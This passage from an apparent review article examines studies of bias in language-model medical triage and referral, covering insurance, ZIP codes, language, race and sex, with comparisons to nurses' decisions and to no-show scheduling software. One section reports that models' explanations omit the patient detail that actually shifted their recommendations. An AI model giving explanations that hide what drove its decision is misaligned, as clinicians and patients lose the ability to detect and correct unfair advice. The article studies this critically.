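Liu and colleagues interpret the extra transfers as a possible refusal to treat. Family doctors in China don't have a compulsory role as gatekeepers, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned to transfer patients who might not be able to pay. The higher transfer rate for low-income patients fits this explanation, but the count doesn't distinguish a refusal from a transfer to a cheaper public hospital or to a larger one with more specialists. The prompt asked for likely diagnoses, diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and the next steps in testing and treatment. The models suggested transfers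 without being asked whether the hospital should keep the patient.

Insurance had less effect on the medical content of the answers. In 2 of the 19 cases, it changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis experts preferred, and both times they ranked it higher for the insured patient. Income changed that ranking in 5 cases. None of the five details significantly changed how often the models recommended advanced imaging (CT, MRI or ultrasound). The Mount Sinai preprint, by contrast, had found that models recommended more testing for high-income patients.

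In a separate experiment, the same team gave the models eight vignettes and asked how strongly they agreed with 22 statements about the patients. Insurance status affected the ratings for seven statements. The models rated uninsured, low-income and minority patients as having less healthy relationships with other people. Whether a patient can pay for treatment has no obvious bearing on their relationships, so at least some of what these models associate with missing insurance is a judgement about the person.

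The results may not transfer well to the United States. In the national data that Liu and colleagues use for comparison, only 0.5% of Chinese patients with high blood pressure had no health insurance, so half of the test prompts described a very unusual patient. In the United States, about one person in twelve is uninsured. The three models were also general-purpose, and all of them now have newer versions.

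### ChatGPT Health and obstacles to care

Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at obstacles to care in their test of ChatGPT Health. Half of the 960 prompts included a remark about limited insurance, transport difficulties or work commitments, placed after the symptoms and just before the request for an answer.

| Outcome | No obstacle mentioned | Obstacle mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended care was too low (clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner) | 19 of 112 (17.0%) | 16 of 112 (14.3%) |
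| Recommendation shifted (borderline cases) | 17 of 240 (7.1%) | 23 of 240 (9.6%) |

Neither difference was significant, but the uncertainty is wide. For clear cases, the data are compatible with odds of under-triage from about one-eighth as high to about twice as high. A gap as large as the 4.5 points in the Chinese study could easily have gone undetected.

This experiment also tests more than insurance. A patient without a car may find it harder to reach an emergency room, and one who can't leave work may want to put off a clinic visit. A model that took these problems into account might change its advice in different directions, and the effects could cancel out in the total. The borderline result counts shifts in either direction, so they don't cancel out, but it doesn't show whether patients with obstacles got more or less urgent advice.

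Each of the tool's four levels combines urgency with a place or type of care, so even a clear shift between levels would not show which of the two the remark had affected.

### The same headache in different places

Many patients never mention insurance to a chatbot, but their address may be on the intake form. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested how much a patient's location affects the triage recommendations of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. The patient was 38 and had had a headache for two weeks that painkillers did not relieve, along with worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong chose the case because it is ambiguous enough for context to change the recommendation.

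The model rated severity from 1 to 10 and chose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and care at home. Each version ran 30 times. When the question was in English and gave no location, Gemini chose the emergency room in 9 of the 30 runs. It did so in 2 runs when an added sentence placed the patient in Tokyo, and in none when the added sentence placed the patient in Mumbai.

Wong also wrote the question in five other languages, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

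| Language of the question | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Without a location, the average severity rating stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 in all six languages, even though the recommended destination changed. To check that Gemini had understood the Japanese version, Wong had it translate the text into English and then assess the translation. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 11 of 30 runs, close to its result for the English version.

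Wong concludes that Gemini infers the patient's country from the language and applies that country's customs, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. The Tokyo and Mumbai results support this, because only the place changed and the language stayed the same. But the explanation is incomplete, because if language mattered only as a clue to location, stating a US location should have brought all six versions close to the English rate of 40%. The Chinese version reached 96.7% and the Arabic one 90%. Gemini may have inferred that a patient writing in Chinese from the United States was a visitor or recent immigrant with no regular doctor, though the experiment doesn't test this.

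The counts are also small. The drop from 9 to 2 emergency referrals for Tokyo would occur by chance about once in 24 comparisons, which barely meets the usual threshold for significance. No clinicians from any of the countries assessed the case, so neither 30% nor 0% can be taken as the correct rate.

### Income cues and ZIP codes in three newer models

A follow-up experiment tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on a headache case of this kind, changing only the patient's socioeconomic status. Some versions stated the patient's insurance, occupation or housing. In others, the only clue to status was a US ZIP code (a five-digit postal code).

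When the cue was stated, all three models sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often. Referral rates varied by 13 percentage points in the least affected model and 50 in the most affected. By contrast, the early version of ChatGPT had offered one uninsured patient a less urgent alternative.

The 50-point spread is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 13-point spread could be noise. Each version that stated a cue ran 30 times, so 13 points is a difference of four answers. Even four emergency referrals out of 30 versus none would not be statistically significant. A spread also compares the highest and lowest results, which will differ somewhat by chance even if the cue has no effect. The stated cues included work and housing, so the spread doesn't measure the effect of insurance alone.

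The ZIP-code test used six pairs of ZIP codes, each with a richer and a poorer area. Overall, Gemini sent patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room 11.4 percentage points more often, and the difference had the same direction in every pair. If ZIP codes made no difference, all six directions would match once in 32 tries, and a pooled gap this large would occur about once in seven million.

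Claude's gap was −0.1 points, so its referral rates were nearly identical for rich and poor areas. GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 2.0 points, but the poorer area had the higher rate in only two of the six pairs. Neither result shows a consistent effect. Both models had reacted when the patient's status was stated, so they may not connect a bare ZIP code with income, or may not act on the connection.

Another possibility is a ceiling or floor effect, in which a model almost always or almost never chooses the emergency room. In a related experiment with the same three models and the same kind of headache, Claude sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women. GPT-5.4-mini sent 66.7% of the men and 6.7% of the women. The patient's sex can therefore move Claude's rate close to either extreme, leaving little room for a ZIP code to change it.

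Gemini's rate in Wong's English version was 30%, so it could rise or fall. The headache case may be closer to the point where Gemini's recommendation switches than to the equivalent point for the other two models. A fair comparison would give each model several cases and keep those in which that model recommends the emergency room about half the time. Without that comparison, the results show that ZIP codes affect Gemini's recommendations, but they are poor evidence that ZIP codes don't affect those of Claude and GPT-5.4-mini.

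The follow-up also tested adding a single sentence to the standing instructions as a remedy. Gemini's ZIP-code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, but some or all of that fall may be due to chance. The significance of the original gap implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the second measurement was equally precise and the instruction had no effect, a change this large would still occur about once in 15 tries. An effect of this size is plausible, but the evidence is too weak for a clinic to rely on. Even if the instruction does halve the gap, a difference of 58 emergency referrals per 1,000 patients remains between the two kinds of area.

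A single author ran the experiment, which has not been peer reviewed. Its main weakness is that it used only one set of symptoms, whereas Aljohani and colleagues added a line about insurance to hundreds of real children's records.

### A full address in a referral letter

A different method is to let the model write freely and examine the text. In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven commercial models to write a referral and treatment plan as the family doctor of a five-year-old boy with poorly controlled asthma. The models included GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.

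The researchers changed only the boy's name and address. He was named Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington, and he lived in Palo Alto, a wealthy city in California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. Each model wrote 20 plans for each of the four combinations, for a total of 560 plans across all models. A program counted words and phrases about money, such as "copayment", "charity care" and "insurance".

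| Patient | Money terms per 1,000 words | Plans that mention distance or travel | Plans that recommend a social worker or similar helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.00 | 67.9% | 27.9% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.94 | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.73 | 99.3% | 70.7% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.54 | 100.0% | 77.9% |

After adjustment for length and differences between the models, the Indianola address multiplied the rate of money terms by 2.4. The name DeShawn raised it by 47%, but this result is less certain. When the researchers averaged the 20 plans in each group, so that repeated answers from one model no longer counted as independent evidence, the effect of the address remained significant but the effect of the name fell just short of significance.

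An address indicates more than income. Indianola is also far from specialist hospitals, so a plan that ignored the journey would be worse. So would a plan that left out a social worker who could help the family with insurance forms. Liu and colleagues accept that much of the difference may be appropriate, but they are concerned about plans that dwell on a family's lack of money without organising any help. In 467 of the 560 plans, no practical support of this kind came before the medical treatment.

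The test had a complete ceiling effect for the choice of hospital. In every plan, whatever the name and address, the first institution the program recognised was a leading children's or specialist centre. The referrals may still have differed in quality, because the program checked only whether the hospital was on a list, not whether the family could get there or how soon the boy would have an appointment.

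### Explanations that leave out the cue

In Wong's experiment, a clinic could not have caught these shifts by reading the model's explanations. Gemini's explanations described pressure inside the skull and the need for an MRI scan in every language, and did not mention location. In the follow-up on income, the explanations also stayed nearly identical in clinical content across the versions, even though the referral rates differed by up to 50 points. A reviewer who read one of these answers would have found a sensible medical argument for whichever destination the model had chosen.

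The answer format may be partly responsible. Wong required each answer to give the diagnosis, severity, urgency, destination and tests before the reasoning. A language model produces text in order, so if Gemini followed the list, it wrote the explanation after choosing the destination. Such an explanation can justify the choice without describing how the model arrived at it. Putting the reasoning first might reveal more of what influenced the choice, though a model can still leave something out.

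Models often discuss money when they answer at length, but how much they discuss it is a poor guide to what they recommend. ChatGPT mentioned insurance in more than a third of its answers to Nastasi and colleagues, and the asthma plans contained plenty of financial advice. The asthma plans for Indianola had more than twice as many money terms as those for Palo Alto, yet the first hospital was always from the same top group. Gemini's answers to the headache question didn't visibly refer to the patient's location, yet the recommended destination changed with it. A reviewer searching for words like "uninsured" would have flagged the asthma plans but missed the change in Gemini's answers.

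Comparing answers to matched versions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model discloses, but the tester has to know which cue to change. Someone who tested only stated insurance in Claude and Gemini would have found that both react to it but missed that Gemini also reacts to a ZIP code.

### Is the emergency room a sensible answer?

The extra emergency referrals most likely reflect an assumption that no clinic will see an uninsured patient soon, whereas an American emergency room has to examine anyone who comes in. The models may rate the uninsured patient no sicker than the insured one and still send her to the emergency room. Wong's results show the same pattern for location, where the severity rating stayed steady but the recommended place of care changed.

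If that is what happens, the advice can be defended, particularly in the headache case, where worsening vision makes a long wait risky.

When an emergency visit and a prompt appointment are both acceptable, access to care is a legitimate reason to prefer one of them. Wong describes the symptoms as clinically ambiguous and chose them for that reason, and the location experiment included no clinicians who could supply a reference answer. One objection is that the insured patient has the same symptoms, so if they are dangerous enough to need examination today, the models are under-triaging her by not sending her to the emergency room too. This objection would be stronger if the emergency room were clearly the correct answer, as with crushing chest pain, where insurance should not affect where a patient is sent.

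The cost of the visit is a more serious problem. The follow-up calls the shift protective because poorer patients get more urgent care. But an uninsured patient who turns out to have a tension headache may go home with a large bill, and fear of another may keep her away next time. The early ChatGPT responded to the same lack of insurance by suggesting a cheaper clinic instead of more urgent care. An assumption about access can therefore explain a shift in either direction, which makes it easy to apply after the fact and hard to refute.

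The defence is also much weaker for a ZIP code than for a statement that the patient has no insurance, because most people in a poor area are insured and some people in a rich one are not. When Gemini changes its recommendation because of a ZIP code, it treats the patient according to the average of her neighbours. Its explanation doesn't mention this, so she can't correct it. If she already has an appointment tomorrow morning, the emergency referral may waste her time and money.

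Access to a clinic can't explain why the Chinese models rated uninsured patients' relationships lower. Those models may work differently from Gemini, but this result is a reason not to assume that every effect of insurance comes from practical reasoning.

A direct test would add the same sentence to the insured and uninsured versions, such as "A free clinic nearby can see the patient tomorrow morning." If assumptions about access cause the gap, the gap should shrink or disappear. If the model still sends the uninsured patient to the emergency room more often, it must be reacting to something else, such as a learned association between being uninsured and being sicker. Wong's experiment is a partial precedent, in which stating a US location did not eliminate the differences between languages.

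An intake agent could also ask the patient whether she can see a doctor tomorrow. We can learn little from the experiments about how well that would work. ChatGPT asked no follow-up questions in any of the 96 conversations with Nastasi and colleagues. Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask for clarification, so it had to interpret any remark about insurance without further information from the patient.

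## Tests on real emergency records, and how human triage compares

The headache and asthma experiments each used one invented patient. Aljohani and colleagues instead added their lines about insurance, housing and race to the records of patients aged up to 21. Nurses at a large children's hospital had already triaged these patients.

### How the children's audit worked

The 352 real cases are not typical. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe the selection in a companion paper, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*. They started with about 117,600 visits and kept records with a clear complaint, vital signs, examination findings and a past medical history other than "none". They left out patients who had bypassed normal triage and those whose main problem was psychiatric. The cases are therefore unusually well documented, and few of the children had been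 healthy before.

The models read short summaries of the records instead of the nurses' raw notes. In the companion paper, a language model wrote these summaries, and a pediatric emergency physician compared 50 of them with the original notes. The physician judged 90% of the summaries faithful. Most of the others left something out, and none contained invented facts.

The team tested 39 lines. Some named a race, an insurance status or a housing situation, and others described how the child had arrived or how busy the department was. The prompt listed race, language, insurance and housing among the details that must not affect the level, so if one of these shifted the level, the model also failed to follow an instruction.

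The any-shift rate is the share of answers that changed at all, which is the sum of the under-triage and over-triage shift rates. The team also reports a significant-shift rate, the share of answers that moved by more than one level, for example from 2 to 4. "Significant" here refers to the size of the shift, not to statistical significance.

Aljohani and colleagues call every shift "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for shifts without clinical justification. Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency of 27.56% of cases when a line was added about an ambulance crew calling ahead. That shift is probably clinically justified, because crews call ahead about patients who worry them.

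### Sensitivity to added text is not the same as bias

The "commercial coverage" line changed 70 of Qwen2.5-7B's 352 answers, and the "uninsured" line changed 69. The model still treated insured and uninsured children differently, because the mix of more urgent and less urgent shifts differed between the two lines. The last column of the table below gives the number of less urgent shifts minus the number of more urgent ones.

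| Line added for Qwen2.5-7B | Any shift | Less urgent | More urgent | Net move towards less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 19.89% | 18.47% | 1.42% | 17.0 points |
| Uninsured | 19.60% | 14.49% | 5.11% | 9.4 points |
| Stable housing | 18.75% | 18.18% | 0.57% | 17.6 points |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 18.18% | 2.56% | 15.62% | −13.1 points |
| High-income neighbourhood | 16.19% | 14.49% | 1.70% | 12.8 points |
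| Low-income area | 11.65% | 3.12% | 8.52% | −5.4 points |
| Speaks English | 19.03% | 14.20% | 4.83% | 9.4 points |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.85% | 8.81% | 17.05% | −8.2 points |

With the commercial insurance line, 65 children moved to a less urgent level and 5 to a more urgent one, a net move of 60. With the uninsured line, 51 became less urgent and 18 more urgent, a net move of 33. The commercial insurance line therefore moved a net 27 more children, or 7.7 percentage points, to a less urgent level than the uninsured line did.

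Both insurance lines lowered urgency overall, and the decrease they share can't be due to whether the patient had insurance. It may come from adding any text after the clinical facts, or from mentioning insurance at all. The audit didn't include a neutral line, such as "Form completed at the front desk", which would help to separate these explanations. Reassuring lines on other subjects had much the same effect as commercial insurance. Qwen2.5-7B lowered the urgency of 17.90% of cases when the child had an established family doctor, and of 18.18% when the department was quiet. The model may have treated the commercial insurance line as another reassuring detail.

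The published totals don't include the number of children who got different answers under the two insurance lines. That number could be as low as 14, if the lines mostly changed the answers for the same children, or as high as 139, if they changed the answers for entirely different children. In the least favourable case, a net gap of 27 would arise by chance about once in 20 tests, so the insurance effect is probably real but not certain.

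The housing effect was four times as large, at 108 children (31 points), though the two housing lines also had nearly equal totals, with 66 and 64 changes. As in the headache experiments, the model rated poorer patients as more urgent. It also rated children as more urgent when the family needed an interpreter.

But a line about an active substance-use disorder lowered urgency more often than it raised it, making 19.89% of answers less urgent and 6.53% more urgent. A psychiatric diagnosis made 14.20% more urgent and 1.70% less urgent. The net effects of the lines for White and Black children differed by one case.

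### Why larger and medical models did worse

GPT-OSS-120B has about 17 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Qwen2.5-7B, but its answers were much less consistent. It changed 52.8% of them when a line about race or language was added, and 56.8% when the line was about insurance, income or housing. About a fifth of all its answers changed by more than one level.

MedGemma-27B-IT, a model that Google developed for medicine, changed about 41% of its answers in both groups. Most of these changes were by more than one level (roughly 30% of all answers). After lines about insurance, income or housing, its answers became less urgent in 37.29% of cases and more urgent in only 3.71%. After a line about race or language, a text-only version of the model changed over half of its answers by more than one level.

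Prejudice is unlikely to be the main cause of shifts this large across so many different lines. Part of the reaction may have been to the format, since the line about insurance or race was itself a field and a value, and the companion paper found that these models also react strongly to layout. Aljohani and colleagues gave them the same patients both as a written summary and as a list of fields such as complaint and vital signs. MedGemma-27B-IT disagreed with the nurse's level in 45.45% of cases with the summary and 82.41% with the list. For GPT-OSS-120B, disagreement rose from 52.56% to 76.70%. Whatever the cause, a hospital shouldn't use such a model for triage, since an extra box on a form could move a child from level 2 to level 4.

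The audit also covered 245 practice cases in the style of the ESI handbook. GPT-OSS-120B changed only 26 to 28% of its answers on these, about half its rate on the hospital records. Practice cases usually point to one correct level, so the lower rate fits the earlier finding that cues matter most when a case is ambiguous. But the text-only MedGemma was no steadier on the practice cases and still changed about three-quarters of its answers.

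### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 117,247 case summaries from the hospital, each labeled with the triage level the nurse had chosen, and on 245 handbook cases. The model's disagreement with nurses fell from 51.70% to 25.85% of test cases. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, disagreed in 56.98% of the same cases.

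Nurses' triage levels are an imperfect standard. When physicians reviewed 100 of the test cases, they agreed with the nurse in 74%, nearly the same rate as the tuned model. Some of the model's remaining disagreement with nurses may therefore reflect inconsistency among the nurses rather than poor performance by the model.

Fine-tuning also made the model's answers more consistent. On average, the 39 lines changed 19.7% of the original model's answers and 6.0% of the tuned model's. The team reports lower overall rates, 16.02% and 5.27%, but the fall is similar. The gap between stable and unstable housing shrank from 108 children to 13. The insurance gap shrank much less, from 27 to 16, so insurance now had a slightly larger effect than housing. Commercial coverage still lowered the assigned urgency in 7.67% of cases.

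The hospital data probably helped because they linked the triage level to clinical facts. The team lists fields for age, complaint, vital signs, examination findings and medical history, but not for race, insurance or housing, so the model had little chance to learn a direct link between those three and a nurse's decision. The notes could still contain indirect clues.

The seizure line that made the tuned model raise the urgency in every case was one of eight positive controls. The table gives the results for six of them.

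| Added finding | Original model became more urgent | Tuned model became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue skin, needs immediate help to breathe | 94.60% | 100% |
| Having a seizure on arrival | 85.80% | 100% |
| Severe breathing difficulty, low oxygen | 85.80% | 92.61% |
| New confusion | 77.84% | 89.49% |
| Pain of 10 out of 10, can't be comforted | 63.92% | 89.77% |
| Likely to need tests, scans, fluids and medication | 35.80% | 39.49% |

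The tuned model responded more than the original to every danger sign and less to social details. Its rates below 100% aren't necessarily errors, since new confusion calls for level 2 and some children were probably already at that level. Similarly, a need for several resources should move only children at levels 4 and 5 to level 3. These clinical findings are all obvious, though, so the controls don't show whether the model would respond to a subtle one.

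Aljohani and colleagues raise a concern about the tuned model's answers during a surge. Adding a line about an overnight or weekend surge made 10.51% of the answers less urgent, but adding a line about an ordinary weekday made 6.53% less urgent. After subtracting the share of answers that became more urgent in each case, the surge line lowered urgency by only 2 percentage points more than the weekday line did.

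On the handbook cases, the tuned model kept its answer about 96% of the time. The team presents these cases as an external test, but the model's training data included 245 cases of the same kind, which may well be the same ones. The hospital cases are stronger evidence, but they come from a single hospital. Their cues were also short standard lines at the end of a summary, whereas a real note might mention homelessness in passing.

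### Sex and race in seven models

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, used another set of real records to test the effects of patients' sex and race. A longer journal version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, followed in 2026. Their 205 cases came from the freely available part of MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of American emergency records. They wrote 12 versions of each case, making the patient a man and a woman in each of six racial groups. After they dropped patients with mostly missing data, 2,280 prompts remained, which at 12 per patient is 190 patients.

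Every version stated a sex and a race, so the study can't show the effect of mentioning race compared with leaving it out. All 12 versions have the same form, so any general reaction to added text should cancel out when the versions are compared.

Race had a statistically significant effect in five of the seven models, after a correction for multiple tests. Sex had a significant effect in three: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. All three rated women as more urgent than men, by an average of 0.11 to 0.27 of a level. The largest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. That is a difference of two-thirds of a level, though the journal version calls it nearly a full level.

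The averages in Lee and colleagues' preprint support its claim that no model ranked White men first, but not its stronger claim that White men were consistently the least preferred group across all models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave White men the second most urgent average of the 12 groups, although its differences between groups were not significant, and GPT-4o gave American Indian patients the least urgent average.

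The largest gaps may come from few patients. All 12 of GPT-4o-mini's averages fit whole-number triage levels for 65 patients (for example, 155 ÷ 65 for Native Hawaiian women and 198 ÷ 65 for White men). GPT-4o's averages fit 44 patients, and Llama-3.1-70B's fit the full 190. Some models probably often failed to give a usable level, and the team kept only patients with a complete set of answers. If so, the results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o describe a minority of patients, who may not resemble the rest.

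In the most encouraging result, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 of a level to 0.23 when the team asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering. But the averages with reasoning appear to come from a sample of 129 patients, so some of the fall may be due to a change in which patients were included. In GPT-4o, the combined effect of sex and race became significant only when the model reasoned first.

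The results for o3-mini, which reasons by default, are more convincing. Its 12 averages, apparently for all 190 patients, were all between 2.84 and 2.91, and none of the differences was significant. Gemini 2.0 Flash also produced even results without reasoning, so reasoning isn't the only way to get them. Developers have since released newer versions of all seven models, so these figures are a poor guide to current products.

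### Nurses tend to err in the other direction on race

Studies of human triage mostly find that nurses give Black and Hispanic patients less urgent levels than White patients. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States by patients with one of five common complaints. Nurses rated White patients as more urgent than Hispanic patients for all five complaints, and as more urgent than Black patients for all but shortness of breath.

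The table below compares some of these averages with those Lee and colleagues report for men. A positive difference means that Black patients got a less urgent level.

| Who chose the level | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, falls | 2.91 | 3.11 | +0.20 |
| Nurses, chest pain | 2.55 | 2.62 | +0.07 |
| Nurses, shortness of breath | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.90 | +0.06 |
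| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | −0.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | −0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | −0.46 |

Five of the seven models reverse the nurses' pattern, the same five in which race had a significant effect. GPT-4o-mini's reversal is more than six times as large as the nurses' gap for chest pain. In the Mount Sinai preprint, models also rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than the control.

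These figures aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues changed only the words for race and sex, while Joseph and colleagues compared different people. White patients in the hospital data had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients, and older people are more likely to be seriously ill. Among patients under 50, the gap for falls was 0.10, half its overall size. The gap for chest pain hardly changed, so age can't explain all of the difference. *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, a study of more than 350,000 encounters in US veterans' hospitals, also accounted for vital signs and which nurse did the triage. Black veterans still got significantly less urgent levels than White veterans.

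Rating Black patients as less urgent would be correct if they arrived with milder illness. Joseph and colleagues looked for signs of this in the billing units that measure how much work a doctor did. Among patients with chest pain, Black patients averaged 4.32 units and White patients 3.55, a 22% difference, even though nurses had rated the Black patients as less urgent. This suggests that the nurses underestimated how urgent these patients were. But the units also depend on how thoroughly doctors document a visit. In contrast, an earlier study, *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, links White patients' more urgent levels to more of these units.

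The models' reversal would be a useful correction only if the models raised the urgency of the particular Black patients whom nurses underrate. No experiment here tests whether they do, and a model that reacts to the word "Black" will also raise the urgency of patients whose level was already right.

### When a model learns from nurses

Copying does seem to occur when a model learns from nurses' decisions and can see the patient's identity during training. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce the triage levels in Bordeaux University Hospital's records. A second model swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 test records, leaving the medical content unchanged. Two reviewers checked 500 of the rewritten French records and found no changes to the medical facts.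 The team then repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV data.

The study used the trained model as a stand-in for the nurses to examine their recorded decisions. In Bordeaux, swapping the patient's sex changed 8.4% of the levels, but most of the changes cancelled out. The same case was only 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level as a woman than as a man. In the American data, the swap changed 28.2% of levels, with a net difference of 2.2 points. The share of levels that changed was therefore about eight times the net difference in France and 13 times in the United States.

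In one variation, the team changed only the words in the notes and left the separate sex field as it was. The model's triage levels became more urgent on balance for both swaps, by 10.3 points for men rewritten as women and by 12.3 points for women rewritten as men. Sex can't explain the shift, because it went the same way in both cases. The mismatch between the edited notes and the rest of the record may have caused it. Someone who tested only one direction could have reported a large bias that didn't exist.

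In the main result, women were at a slight disadvantage, whereas three of Lee and colleagues' general-purpose models favoured them. To find the source of the disadvantage, Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained the model on American records with all signs of sex removed. Before retraining, men's average triage level was 0.033 more urgent than women's. Afterwards, the difference was 0.0005, indistinguishable from zero, and the model agreed with the nurses slightly better.

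This may also explain why the tuned Qwen model didn't learn a racial gap from the nurses' decisions, since the hospital fields it was trained on didn't include race. The reason general-purpose models lean the other way is less clear. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they later trained the models to behave safely, but the paper doesn't test this.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues warn that their model reproduces written records, not what happens at the bedside. A nurse also sees how ill the patient looks, and may describe the same symptoms differently in a man and a woman. Changing the pronouns in a record doesn't remove that difference. The effect is also tiny, averaging about a hundredth of a triage level per patient in Bordeaux.

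### Insurance and where patients go

Most evidence on how insurance affects human decisions concerns what happens after triage. In *Association Between Insurance Status and Access to Hospital Care in Emergency Department*, Venkatesh, Chou and colleagues (2019) analysed 215,028 visits for pneumonia, asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, usually from smoking) at 160 American hospitals with intensive care. Venkatesh told Popular Science, in *Emergency rooms push Medicaid patients out more often than privately-insured people*, that any hospital can treat these conditions. A lack of specialists is therefore unlikely to explain why these patients are transferred.

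Hospitals were more likely to discharge or transfer uninsured patients than privately insured ones, and more likely to transfer Medicaid patients. Venkatesh and colleagues adjusted for differences in risk, but may not have captured all of them. AJMC's *Does insurance status affect hospital care for pulmonary patients* quotes an editorial noting that uninsured people often have no regular doctor and may come to the emergency room with milder illness. That could explain the extra discharges, but it explains the transfers less well, since a patient with a mild illness could go home.

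On average, the three Chinese models that Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested leaned the same way as American hospitals. This is the closest match between models and people on insurance, although the models and hospitals come from different countries. If the models learned the pattern from accounts of real care, they are reproducing a practice that critics call "dumping".

Uninsured patients were more likely to be transferred when they could have stayed, but a transfer can also be the better outcome. *Interfacility Transfer of Uninsured vs Insured Patients With ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* looked at a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery, which many hospitals can't provide. In California, uninsured patients had lower odds of a transfer than insured patients, even at hospitals without that treatment, where they may have needed one.

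Insurance can also produce racial differences even when nobody considers race. *Interfacility Transfers from the Emergency Department for Non-contracted Insurance Status* (Holzman, Aaron and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one academic emergency department, transfers of patients whose insurer had no contract with the hospital disproportionately affected minority patients. An experiment that changes race but keeps insurance fixed can't detect this kind of effect.

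All of these studies start with patients who are already in the emergency room, so they can't show whether a nurse on the telephone would send uninsured callers there more often, as the models did in the headache experiments.

### The same cases for people and models

Models reverse the human pattern on race most clearly when they judge urgency, and the reversal may not extend to tests and treatment. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models recommended better treatment for White patients than for Black patients with identical clinical information, which resembles existing inequalities in care. Joseph and colleagues note that doctors tend to order fewer CT scans for Black and Hispanic patients, and GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in the study by Zack and colleagues.

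The most direct comparison would give clinicians and models the same cases with the same cues changed. The 2023 study of ChatGPT-4, Bard and clinicians did this, but on a very small scale. A larger version is harder to run with people than with models, because a nurse who sees the same chest pain twice, once in a Black patient and once in a White one, will guess the purpose of the study. Each nurse can therefore rate only one version of a case, and differences between nurses add noise. To detect a gap of 0.07 of a level, the size Joseph and colleagues found for chest pain, researchers would need roughly a thousand ratings of each version if individual ratings typically vary by about half a level.

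## Scheduling by predicted no-show: simulations and clinic data

A patient can be triaged correctly and still get a bad appointment. In the best-documented case of unequal scheduling by software, which predates language-model agents, some patients spend longer in the waiting room than others. The software predicts who will miss an appointment and books a second patient into the same slot.

Clinics do this because missed appointments are expensive. UCSF Health, the hospital system of the University of California, San Francisco, loses about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year, according to HealthLeaders. To compensate, a clinic can overbook by scheduling more patients than it has slots, often giving two people the same time (double-booking). If one doesn't come, the doctor can still see the other, but if both come, one has to wait and later patients may be delayed too.

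### How the software fills a session

Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, divide systems that schedule by predicted no-show into two parts. A machine-learning model first estimates each patient's chance of showing up. An optimiser then looks for the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. This sum is lowest when the patients least likely to show up share a slot or have the slot right after a shared one.

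Overbooking based on individual no-show predictions seems to make scheduling more efficient. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites simulations in which this method did better than overbooking by a fixed percentage. The paper describes the clinic's aim as filling slots while limiting overcrowding, but that aim does not specify which patients wait.

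Models predict no-shows from the data a clinic has on file. At Boston Children's Hospital, researchers trained a model on 161,822 primary care appointments, with inputs that included age, gender, insurance type and the share of earlier appointments the patient had missed (*Machine learning approaches to predicting no-shows in pediatric medical appointment*). Other systems use employment or ZIP code. Patients with low incomes miss more appointments, partly because they find it harder to take time off work or pay for transport, and in the United States Black patients are more likely to have low incomes. A model can therefore predict lower attendance for Black patients on average, even if race is not one of its inputs.

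### A worked session with invented numbers

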